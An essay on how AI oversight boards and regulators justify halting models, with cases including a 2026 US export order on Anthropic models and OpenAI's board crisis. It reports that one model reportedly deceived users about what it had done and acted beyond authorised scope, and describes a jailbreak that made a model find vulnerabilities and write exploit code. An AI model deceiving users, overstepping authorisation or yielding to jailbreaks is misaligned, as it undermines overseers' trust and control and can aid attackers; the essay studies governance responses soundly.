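On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do, mostly by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice about its use of data, give a different legal basis for that use, let people object to it, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to let people correct false information about themselves or, if that proved technically impossible, have it erased. A full age-verification system could wait until September. OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. It said it could not yet correct false information, so it offered to erase it. The Garante continued its investigation.

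These conditions worked partly because anyone could check them. Board members could agree on whether OpenAI had published the notice, whatever they thought of ChatGPT. Each ground also had its own remedy, so the developer would have known what to do even if the members disagreed about which ground was the most serious. But notices and forms take little work to produce, and adding a form doesn't stop a model from deceiving people.

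### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic much less detail about its reasons when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak.

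Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

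The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes from it. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and applied "until further notice". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

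Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Reuters story *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026) confirms that Lutnick named this risk in the letter.

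But he did not say what had created the risk. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also finds it odd that he used a regulation about particular countries to restrict nationals of every foreign country. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Although the company knew how to apply for a licence, it did not know what it would have to change to get one.

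### Different reasons, different repairs

Anthropic believed the order was about the jailbreak. If so, the obvious remedy was to block the technique. But officials and reporters gave other reasons, and each would have required a different remedy.

Tom's Hardware relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The remedy for that was to vet customers more strictly, and blocking a jailbreak in Fable would not have helped. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

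Other officials blamed the company's behaviour. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official spoke of the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also claimed Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. People close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

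As members of a board, these officials might well have split like the one in the opening example, but only Lutnick signed the order. The case therefore shows what happens when an authority does not state its reasons, rather than when its members disagree about them. The effect on the developer is similar, because either way it has to guess which repair will end the shutdown.

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the order still in place. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic could not have provided. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible, and Anthropic had said the same about its own models. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough instead, after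 which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". No test could have shown that the company had made that fix.

Four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the missing information on 18 June, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which criteria the department would use to cancel the order, restore public access or grant a licence, how long each decision would take, and who in the administration would make it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) similarly urged the department to state publicly what threat it was addressing and what steps would remove that threat.

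One customer, a Californian company called Legion LegalTech that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, who could not lawfully use the models under the order. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously said that using software over the internet is not an export. Legion dropped the case once the models were back, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the suit did not settle any question about the department's powers.

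### How the June order ended

Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, while Fable stayed offline. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

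The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the department was worried about who could use the models, because it could check a list of organisations. It would make less sense if the jailbreak were the only concern, because the jailbreak worked by getting round Fable's safeguards. Axios added that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreaking concerns.

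On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes his letter. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

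Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. But it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic never accepted that the technique was a serious danger. When it tested older and weaker models, all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability.

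Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier, the promises or the better relationship ended the order. Another developer whose model has a similar jailbreak would not know which to copy. The promises also leave Anthropic unsure of its position, because the government could easily disagree about whether the company is detecting risks well enough.

The order lasted only 18 days, so a shutdown can end quickly even when nobody has published the reasons. But Anthropic could send senior engineers to Washington and speak to officials almost every day. A smaller developer would have had more trouble finding out what the government wanted. Legion, which depended on the models, had no part in the talks.

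Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. A regulator could use such a scale in a restart condition, for example by requiring that no known jailbreak of the model scores above a certain level. The companies would then be helping to write the test for their own products. The first measure would also have favoured Anthropic in June, since other models could do what the jailbroken Fable did.

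### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company that holds back its own model knows its reasons, but outsiders still have to guess them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The quotation in that title is from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), she also said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

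Jain was more specific in an interview with Zeff (2026) for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report. She said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

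Either fault can occur without the other, since a model could overstep its instructions and truthfully report doing so, or stay within them and lie about having finished the work. If OpenAI's decision-makers had been split over which fault justified the halt, fixing one could have produced a majority for release, as in the opening example. Nobody outside the company can tell whether they were split. The Associated Press says that researchers raised the concerns, but it attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole and does not specify whether the chief executive, a delegate or the Safety and Security Committee made it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that people need a way to determine how companies make such choices.

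Press reports disagreed on whether OpenAI might still release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, which suggests that OpenAI would repair the model and then release it. Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release to work on the safety of future models. If Zeff is right, any restart conditions would apply to the next model instead.

The comparison with the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggests what those conditions might be. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so a successor might have to do at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on both deception and scope. Jain's published remarks don't commit OpenAI to this, and Barez pointed out that the company had not publicly defined "scope" or "authorisation". He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does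 not necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI would need to show that the improvement also held in situations the tests did not cover.

In its other recent pause, a week earlier, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition was even vaguer, and only OpenAI could judge when it was met.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). To judge whether it fixed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would need results from the same tests for all three Astra models, with separate scores for deception and for staying within scope. In a single alignment score, a large improvement in one could hide a failure in the other.

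## Who answers for a decision made for different reasons

Suppose that six months after the five-member board in the opening example withdrew its model, researchers show that the model had misunderstood the deception test and had not tried to mislead anyone. Nobody has yet confirmed or refuted the weapons finding. The company wants the board to be accountable for the mistake. This could mean that the board explains its decision, that whoever was at fault takes the blame, or that the board holds itself to the same standard next time.

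The board would struggle to explain the withdrawal, because a majority never agreed on a reason for it. Members voted 3 to 2 against the finding that has since turned out to be false, and 3 to 2 against the weapons finding. A chair who now cited the weapons finding to defend the withdrawal would be relying on a claim that most of the board does not believe. Members 1 to 4 could each explain their own votes, but the company would then have two explanations, one of them known to be wrong.

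Blame is also hard to place. Members 1 and 2 misread the test, but their two votes could not have withdrawn the model without those of members 3 and 4, who did not make that mistake. Member 5 voted against. No single vote decided the outcome, since the withdrawal would still have passed by 3 to 2 if any one of the four had switched sides. But the shared error did make the difference, because the withdrawal would have failed by 2 to 3 if members 1 and 2 had both read the test correctly. The withdrawal may even have been right, since the weapons danger could still be real.

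If three members had signed a shared opinion about deception, the board would have to admit that its test was faulty and replace it for the next model. Because the members gave different reasons, the board has no finding to retract. Members 1 and 2 could quietly change how they read the test or carry on as before, and the company could not accuse the board of abandoning a standard, because the board never adopted one.

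### Holding the group responsible

List and Pettit think a group can be responsible in its own right, in addition to its members. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) sets the same three conditions for groups as for people. The group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which option it takes. A crowd fails the second condition because it has no way to form a judgment. A committee can meet it by forming judgments on the relevant questions and keeping to them from one decision to the next.

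One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a manslaughter prosecution failed. Pettit argues that if we blame only individuals in such cases, we leave some of the responsibility unassigned and give people an incentive to set up organisations in which nobody is ever clearly at fault.

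The main objection to holding a group responsible is that a group acts only through its members, and if they control their own actions, the group seems to have no control left. Pettit answers by comparing a group to boiling water in a flask. A particular molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a group's procedures can ensure that somebody carries out its decision. A sceptic could reply that boiling water is not responsible for anything, so the comparison shows only that a group can cause things.

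The five-member board faces a serious choice and controls the result, so the remaining difficulty is its judgment. Its majority views contradict each other, as in the discursive dilemma, so it has no consistent position to be held to. If it voted on each ground separately and acted on the results, its findings would fit its action, and it could answer for both as a body.

### When no member is responsible

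The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees study what they call *responsibility voids*, in which a group brings about an outcome for which no individual member is morally responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they hold a person responsible for an outcome only under three conditions:

- Agency: the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- Causal relevance: the person's action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
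- Avoidance opportunity: the person had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to contribute to it.

Under the causal condition, members can't escape responsibility just because the majority would have been large enough without them. Four of the five members voted to withdraw the model, when three votes were enough and two were not. The votes of members 1, 2 and 3 were therefore each a necessary part of a sufficient set, even though the decision would have passed with one fewer vote. The same reasoning applies to member 4. Whether members 1 and 2 are responsible then depends on the third condition. If a careful reader would have seen that the model had misunderstood the test, they had a reasonable alternative. If missing this was excusable, they may not have had one, but the same could happen to a single official deciding alone.

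Voting on each ground can create a responsibility void in another way. If the both-grounds board described earlier voted ground by ground, it would withdraw a model that four of its five members wanted to keep. Suppose the model had the dangerous capability but its safeguards were adequate, so the withdrawal was a mistake.

Members 2 and 3 judged both grounds correctly and wanted to keep the model. Their votes on capability still helped cause its withdrawal, and they could have avoided this only by denying something true. If it is too much to ask them to do that, they are not responsible. Members 1, 4 and 5 were wrong about the safeguards, but their error was excusable if the company gave the board misleading test results. If both conditions hold, nobody on the board is responsible for the mistaken withdrawal.

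One objection is that the members knew the voting rule when they joined, so they share responsibility for its results. This objection is stronger if they could have changed the rule than if a legislature imposed it. A void in responsibility may also not always be a problem. If everyone was careful and honest, getting its model back may matter more to the company than finding someone to blame.

The two accounts lead to conflicting advice for people drafting a charter. Voting on each reason separately helps the board answer for its action as a body, but lets individual members disown that action. Voting on the action makes each member responsible for what the board did, but leaves the board with no reason of its own to offer.

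### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board gave the public very little explanation when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 16 November the other four signed a document removing Altman as chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The four made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

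The next day the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without describing any incident. In a second statement that Sunday, the board said his "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. On 21 November, OpenAI agreed to take him back.

The directors have since said much more, largely because Musk's lawsuit required them to testify. In December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission (Fortune, 2023), but she did not say there what Altman had done. In a May 2024 interview, she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). In testimony played at the 2026 trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman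 defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

McCauley similarly testified about "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as lies, complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, and resistance to oversight. She said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

Sutskever had made his case in a 52-page memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

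| | Dishonesty | Oversight by the board | Management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toner | Lack of honesty and candour | Resisted it and manipulated its processes | Management problems |
| McCauley | Lies | Resisted it | Complaints from senior leaders |
| Sutskever | "Consistent pattern of lying" | Not among the memo's opening charges | Undermined executives and set them against each other |

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all accused Altman of dishonesty. A majority of the six-member board was four, so whether the majority shared a reason depends on D'Angelo, whose reasons are less well documented. He signed the dismissal, and the next day the board gave lack of candour as its reason. Sutskever also thought D'Angelo was most likely the person who had asked him for the memo. Unless D'Angelo privately rejected the announced reason, the four shared it. They differed mainly in what they added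 to it. Sutskever stressed the harm to executives, while Toner and McCauley also stressed the harm to the board's ability to supervise.

The directors did disagree about other things. Sutskever had once supported removing Toner from the board, after she published an article that he thought close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also testified that, shortly after the dismissal, the others were much more open than he was to merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Toner disputes his account of those talks. Neither disagreement shows that they had different reasons for dismissing Altman.

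### Six incidents and an outside review

A reason as broad as "not consistently candid" can cover many separate accusations. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a deposition in which a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley, and she agreed that each had played a part. Four of them concerned safety:

- Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board. McCauley said only that the failure to add one had "exacerbated" the directors' concerns.
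- He said that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the safety board's review.
- He said that OpenAI's legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did not need such a review.

The other two were that Altman did not tell the board before releasing ChatGPT and that he falsely claimed McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.

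These are accusations by people who wanted him gone. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also doubted that candour was "the full reason" for his dismissal, according to the Daily Journal. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied.

Sutskever's evidence had weaknesses too. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He did not speak to several people the memo named as witnesses, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. Asked about this in 2025, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If the GPT-4 Turbo incident turned out to be false, the directors could still cite the other five. A pattern is therefore harder to refute than a single incident, but outsiders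 cannot assess it until someone tells them what the incidents were.

After Altman returned, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later agreed that the process was "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience.

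According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. Four of the six incidents on McCauley's list involve safety, but the two accounts are consistent if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety reviews rather than to the safety of the models. In that case, the company would need a different chief executive, or ways of checking what he says, rather than the changes to a model that a safety problem would call for.

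WilmerHale's two conclusions about Altman are also compatible with the directors' accounts, since a board may dismiss a chief executive without having to. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. Neither the dismissal nor the summary gives a later board a standard to apply. One board dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid", and its successor expressed full confidence in him. A future chief executive could not tell from this how much they must tell the board.

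### Why the dismissal lasted only days

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, argues that the dismissal failed because the directors refused to explain their reasons, especially since Murati would not support them in public. He thinks it would have held if they had been open from the start and otherwise acted competently. There is some evidence for this. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They complained in it that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, although the directors had 52 pages of it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, likewise says the directors failed to persuade executives and employees.

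But two people who knew the reasons well also changed sides. One was Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. During the crisis she texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons", yet her signature was the first on the employees' letter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes a recorded deposition in which she still described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

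Sutskever had written the memo, and he also signed the letter. He testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", but he did not say he had stopped believing the accusations.

That fear was reasonable, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under Altman, and employees had a lot of money at stake. Heath describes an exchange in which OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of buying out their equity at $25 billion, excluding Sutskever's shares. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". According to him, executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

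The timing also suggests that the directors were wavering before the employees' letter, which came on the Monday. Altman testified that, the morning after they dismissed him, they asked him to come back. He had an interest in saying so, but he also texted Murati at the time about the board "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Pressure from staff and Microsoft therefore explains the reversal better than the lack of detail in the board's public explanation does. A fuller explanation might have mattered in the first day or two, before employees had committed themselves, but probably only if Murati had confirmed it. Without her confirmation, the directors would have been publishing second-hand accusations that their main source would not defend. The lack of detail did more lasting damage to accountability, because the public needed more than two years of interviews, leaks and litigation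 to learn what the board had meant by "candid".

By then, most of the people who might have answered for the decision had left the board. Of the four who signed, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost or gave up theirs before the public knew the reasons for the decision.

### Signing one's reasons

If each member signs a statement of reasons, outsiders can hold that member accountable for those reasons. In the case of the five-member board, outsiders would see at once that members 1 and 2 had relied on the faulty deception test and that members 3 and 4 had not. Over time, they could check whose findings tended to be right.

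Measuring a member's judgment reliably would take many cases. A member who judges grounds correctly 70% of the time should get about 14 out of 20 right, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time. OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested only two delays by May 2026, according to its chair. Some findings are also never clearly tested, because once a model is withdrawn there is little chance to learn whether it would have done harm. Signed reasons would therefore help people question a member about one decision long before there were enough cases to measure the member's judgment.

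Signing also exposes people to pressure, as the OpenAI case shows. Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear". When the board issued its second statement, Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". In signed opinions, the directors would have had to either identify her as a source by citing her screenshots or leave out some of their best evidence.

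Central banks provide some evidence on how members respond to publicity. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which already published its votes by name, agreed to release transcripts of its meetings with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less willing to disagree openly with the chair during discussions. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but concluded that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly and that the overall effect was probably good.

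These studies concern records of the discussion itself. The Bank of England's committee publishes how each of its nine members voted and, since November 2025, a short statement of each member's reasons, but it does not publish their discussions straight away. An AI board could do the same, so that members could try out an argument in private and abandon it before signing anything.

The pressure of signing an opinion depends on who can punish the signer. In *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that an international court can fully have only two of three things: independent judges, judges accountable to governments through reappointment, and published individual votes. The European Court of Human Rights publishes signed separate opinions, and since 2010 its judges have served a single nine-year term, so no government can refuse to renew a judge whose opinion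 it disliked.

Leaving opinions unsigned does not always protect judges. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and criticised rulings in cases he had helped to decide. The body kept individual opinions anonymous but disclosed which members were assigned to each case. On an AI board of four or five, a company could probably guess who wrote each opinion. A fixed term that the company can neither shorten nor renew would protect members better than anonymity.

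Lawsuits are a smaller risk for a decision about a model than for one about a person, because a model cannot sue for defamation, although its developer might sue over a false statement about its product. Delaware law lets a corporation's charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. But a director who signs a statement that a chief executive lied may have to defend it in a defamation suit. Sutskever's memo repeated claims about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs that he had heard from Murati and had not checked with them. Members who expect to sign and defend their reasons have a strong incentive to check such claims first and leave out any they cannot support.

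## Whether an AI board should have to state a shared reason

When board members sign separate statements, outsiders learn why each member voted to withdraw a model, but the board has no reason of its own. A charter could require a shared reason by allowing withdrawal only when a majority agrees on one. Supporters of such a rule want boards to be consistent from one case to the next. Critics think members who agree on an action should be free to take it, even if their reasons differ.

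### Pettit's case for common grounds

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Philip Pettit argues that a group needs common grounds because it makes many decisions over time. He imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to raise other spending. For simplicity, the party has three members, each of whom wants a balanced budget:

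| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member A | No | Yes | No |
| Member B | No | No | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Member A of a political party would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would cut defence to pay for other spending, and C would raise taxes. By September the party has promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes, a combination none of its members wants, though each vote looked reasonable at the time. Pettit thinks nobody could take such a party's promises seriously, so a group has to let its earlier commitments limit its later votes, even when a majority would now prefer something else. He calls this collectivising reason.

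An AI board's actions can conflict with its charter even if it publishes no findings that it could later contradict. Suppose the five-member board in the opening example reviews three models in a year. The first behaves like the original model in the deception tests but cannot help with weapons. Only members 1 and 2 vote to withdraw it, so it stays in use. The second gives the same help with weapons as the original model but deceives nobody. Only members 3 and 4 vote to withdraw it, so it stays too. The third both deceives and helps with weapons, and the board withdraws it by 4 to 1. Under the charter, combining two acceptable behaviours should not make a model unacceptable. The third model's developer could reasonably ask which of the two behaviours the board now objects to.

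An opponent of the rule would answer that nobody treated the third developer unfairly. Every member applied the same standard to all three models, and a developer who knew the members' views could have predicted all three votes. Consistency would also require the board to keep the third model because it had cleared the first two, even though four of its five members consider the third dangerous.

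List and Pettit describe a more flexible procedure in *Group Agency*. The group takes a trial vote on each new question and checks the result against its earlier judgments. If the result conflicts with them, members decide which to change. The AI board could keep the third model, or reopen its decision on the first or second. If member 3 came to accept that the first model was deceptive, the board could recall that model and would also have a shared reason to withdraw the third. Members might still choose badly, but they would notice the conflict before the developer did.

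Pettit's argument is more persuasive for bodies that decide many cases. OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested two delays by May 2026, which gave it few chances to contradict itself. A standards body that tested every frontier model would have many more.

### Published reasons need not be shared

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, draw on their experience there in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They urge AI companies to set up independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. They argue that published decisions create precedent, allow criticism and make the body accountable to the public. They also want members to have fixed terms and the company to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation. They find Anthropic's Trust too secretive by these standards, and they object that its trustees serve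 only one year at a time.

None of this requires the majority to agree on a reason. A board can publish its reasons even when members 1 and 2 write about deception and members 3 and 4 write about weapons. If three members accept a weapons finding and classify it, the board has a shared reason but hasn't published it.

Critics can examine two separate opinions as easily as one shared opinion, and perhaps more easily, since the members do not have to make their arguments vaguer to agree on a text. The public can hold each member to what she wrote. But two incompatible opinions are a poor precedent, because a later board would not know which to follow. Precedent therefore depends on a shared reason more than the other two benefits that Yoshino and Lemos describe.

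In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino discussed the article with two legal scholars and gave some evidence of what reasons achieve. Meta had decided to leave up a speech by Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, but took it down when the board ordered it to. Yoshino thinks the board has had more influence, though, through its optional recommendations. One case concerned a post that used a picture of a curtain to suggest that transgender people should hang themselves. The post clearly broke Meta's rules, so ordering its removal was easy, and the more useful question was whether Meta trained its moderators to recognise such disguised attacks.

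A company can obey an order it disagrees with, but it will usually follow optional advice only if someone persuades it. If the same is true of AI companies, a board that cannot agree on what went wrong loses much of its influence, even when its orders are binding. This is one insider's impression, however, and Yoshino and Lemos belong to the kind of institution they recommend, though they call the Oversight Board "a work in progress".

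Yoshino also prefers to judge companies by international human rights law rather than by ethics, which he finds too subjective. A common legal text gives members from different countries a starting point for finding a reason they can all accept. An AI board has no comparable body of law for deciding when a false answer counts as deception.

The Oversight Board as a whole addressed AI companies in an open letter on 1 October 2026, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the letter called for oversight bodies that have diverse members, do not work in isolation and are independent of the companies they oversee. Diverse members may notice more dangers, but may also find it harder to agree on which one justifies a withdrawal.

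An essay in Just Security proposes spreading oversight among independent boards, civil-society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. These other bodies could help resolve some of a board's disagreements. For example, if the board published its disagreement about deception, a university laboratory could run a test to settle it.

### Sunstein's case for agreeing on less

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument for leaving deep disagreements unresolved. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he points out that people can agree to protect an endangered species for very different reasons. Some believe we have duties to nature, others worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others hope the species will provide a medicine. They can protect it without settling who is right. Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people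 accept a result, and usually a modest principle that explains it, without accepting the same general theory.

He thinks such agreements suit courts particularly well. Judges have many cases and little time, and most are not philosophers. They show respect for each other by keeping to modest principles, since nobody has to give up her deepest convictions to join an opinion. The losing party can accept defeat in one case without being told that its whole worldview is wrong. The law can also change more easily as people's values change if judges have not tied it to one grand theory.

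An American ethics commission worked in much this way in the 1970s, when its eleven members had to recommend rules for medical and psychological research on human subjects. Albert Jonsen, who served on it, and Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, recall in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that members largely agreed about particular kinds of research but gave different reasons. If the commission had insisted on one moral theory, it might never have recommended anything. It did eventually publish three broad principles in its *Belmont Report*: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

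Sunstein's argument clearly covers some disagreements on an AI board. Suppose all five members find that a model deceives its overseers. One objects because lying violates people's rights, another because nobody can test a model that lies, and a third because deception could eventually lead to humans losing control of AI. The developer does not need to know which of them is right about ethics, because the fix is the same. "The model deceives its overseers" is the kind of modest principle Sunstein has in mind, and it would also satisfy a charter that required a shared reason, so Pettit and Sunstein need not disagree about this case.

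In the opening example, however, the members disagree on facts about the model. They all accept the charter's rule that either danger is enough, so in a sense they agree on the theory. They share no modest principle below that rule.

Some of Sunstein's reasons apply in this case. The board may have too little time to settle the facts, and it can protect the public without settling them. Both findings could also be true, just as a species can be both ecologically important and a source of medicine.

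His point about respect applies less well to an AI board. Asking a religious judge to endorse a secular theory of morality may offend her conscience, but asking member 3 to look again at a deception test does not. More testing might also settle a dispute about deception, unlike a dispute about whether we have duties to nature. A board therefore has less excuse for leaving factual disagreements alone once the emergency is over.

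The reasons also affect what happens next. Everyone who wants to save the species can support the same nature reserve, whatever their motives, but the board members want different changes to the model. Members 1 and 2 want the developer to make it honest, and members 3 and 4 want it to stop answering questions about pathogens. This difference would matter much less if the board were banning the model permanently, and Sunstein's argument would then fit better.

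The argument that a board shouldn't have to state a shared reason, out of respect for its members' differing views, is weakest when their reasons contradict each other. For example, members who disagree about whether a medical model failed its test on purpose can still agree that hospitals should stop using it. But some of them are wrong about a question of fact, and it would be odd to ignore the error out of respect.

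### Speed and secrecy

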